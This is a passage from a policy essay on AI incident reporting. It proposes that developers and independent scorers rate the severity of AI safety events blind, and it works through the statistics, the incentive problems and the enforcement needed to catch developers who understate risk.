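One way to divide the work is by severity. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one advocate suggests mandatory reports for events such as deaths and infrastructure disruption, and voluntary reports for near misses. This fits the pattern that Wei and Heim found in other industries. But the developer would usually have to judge how severe an event was before anyone outside had seen it. Companies could also leave out near misses, the events a precursor program most needs, because reporting them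 would be voluntary.

Another option is to score each event twice. The developer scores the event and seals the result. An outside scorer then scores the same evidence without seeing the developer's score, and a third party opens both. This keeps the developer's expertise while making it harder to skew the scores unnoticed.

The comparison only works across many events. Suppose two honest scorers typically differ by a factor of ten on a single event, and a developer understates its scores by a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, the typical difference is 1 and the bias is 0.48, so the number of events needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias is about:

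(2.8 × 1 / 0.48)² ≈ 34

That is about as many cases as four developers together disclosed between July and October 2026. If the scorers typically differed by a factor of three instead of ten, about ten events would be enough, so training scorers to agree could help as much as collecting several times more cases. Even then, a consistent gap wouldn't show who was wrong, because the outside scorer could be too pessimistic. As a partial check, both could score a few events that developers have rerun many times and compare their scores with the results.

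The program should not average the two scores, because a developer could pull the average down by submitting a very low score. A developer that expected an outside score of 10⁻³ could submit 10⁻⁷ and get 10⁻⁵, the average on a logarithmic scale. Taking the higher score avoids this, but if honest scorers typically differ tenfold, it inflates the results by a factor of about 2.5. The higher score is therefore good for deciding what to investigate, but because it is a poor basis for estimating total risk, the program should publish both series for totals.

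If only one of the two scores exceeds a threshold for action, the developer should have to produce evidence for the lower score. The NRC already asks licensees for similar evidence when they claim that another pump would have prevented core damage. A developer that says its monitor would have stopped an agent could rerun the event while the outside scorer watches.

Scoring every event twice would take a lot of work, so the outside scorer could score all the events that the developer rated as serious and a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed because a developer could hide a dangerous event by giving it a low score. The outside scorer would also need to search some of the logs itself to find events that never entered the program.

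Someone other than the outside scorer should hold the power to act on the scores. If the scorer could halt a training run, the developer would have more reason to dispute every score and withhold evidence. A regulator could instead require the developer to respond in writing to any score above an agreed level, by a set deadline, and to name the manager responsible. Until a regulator has that power, the developer's board could publicly commit to the same procedure, although it could also withdraw that commitment.
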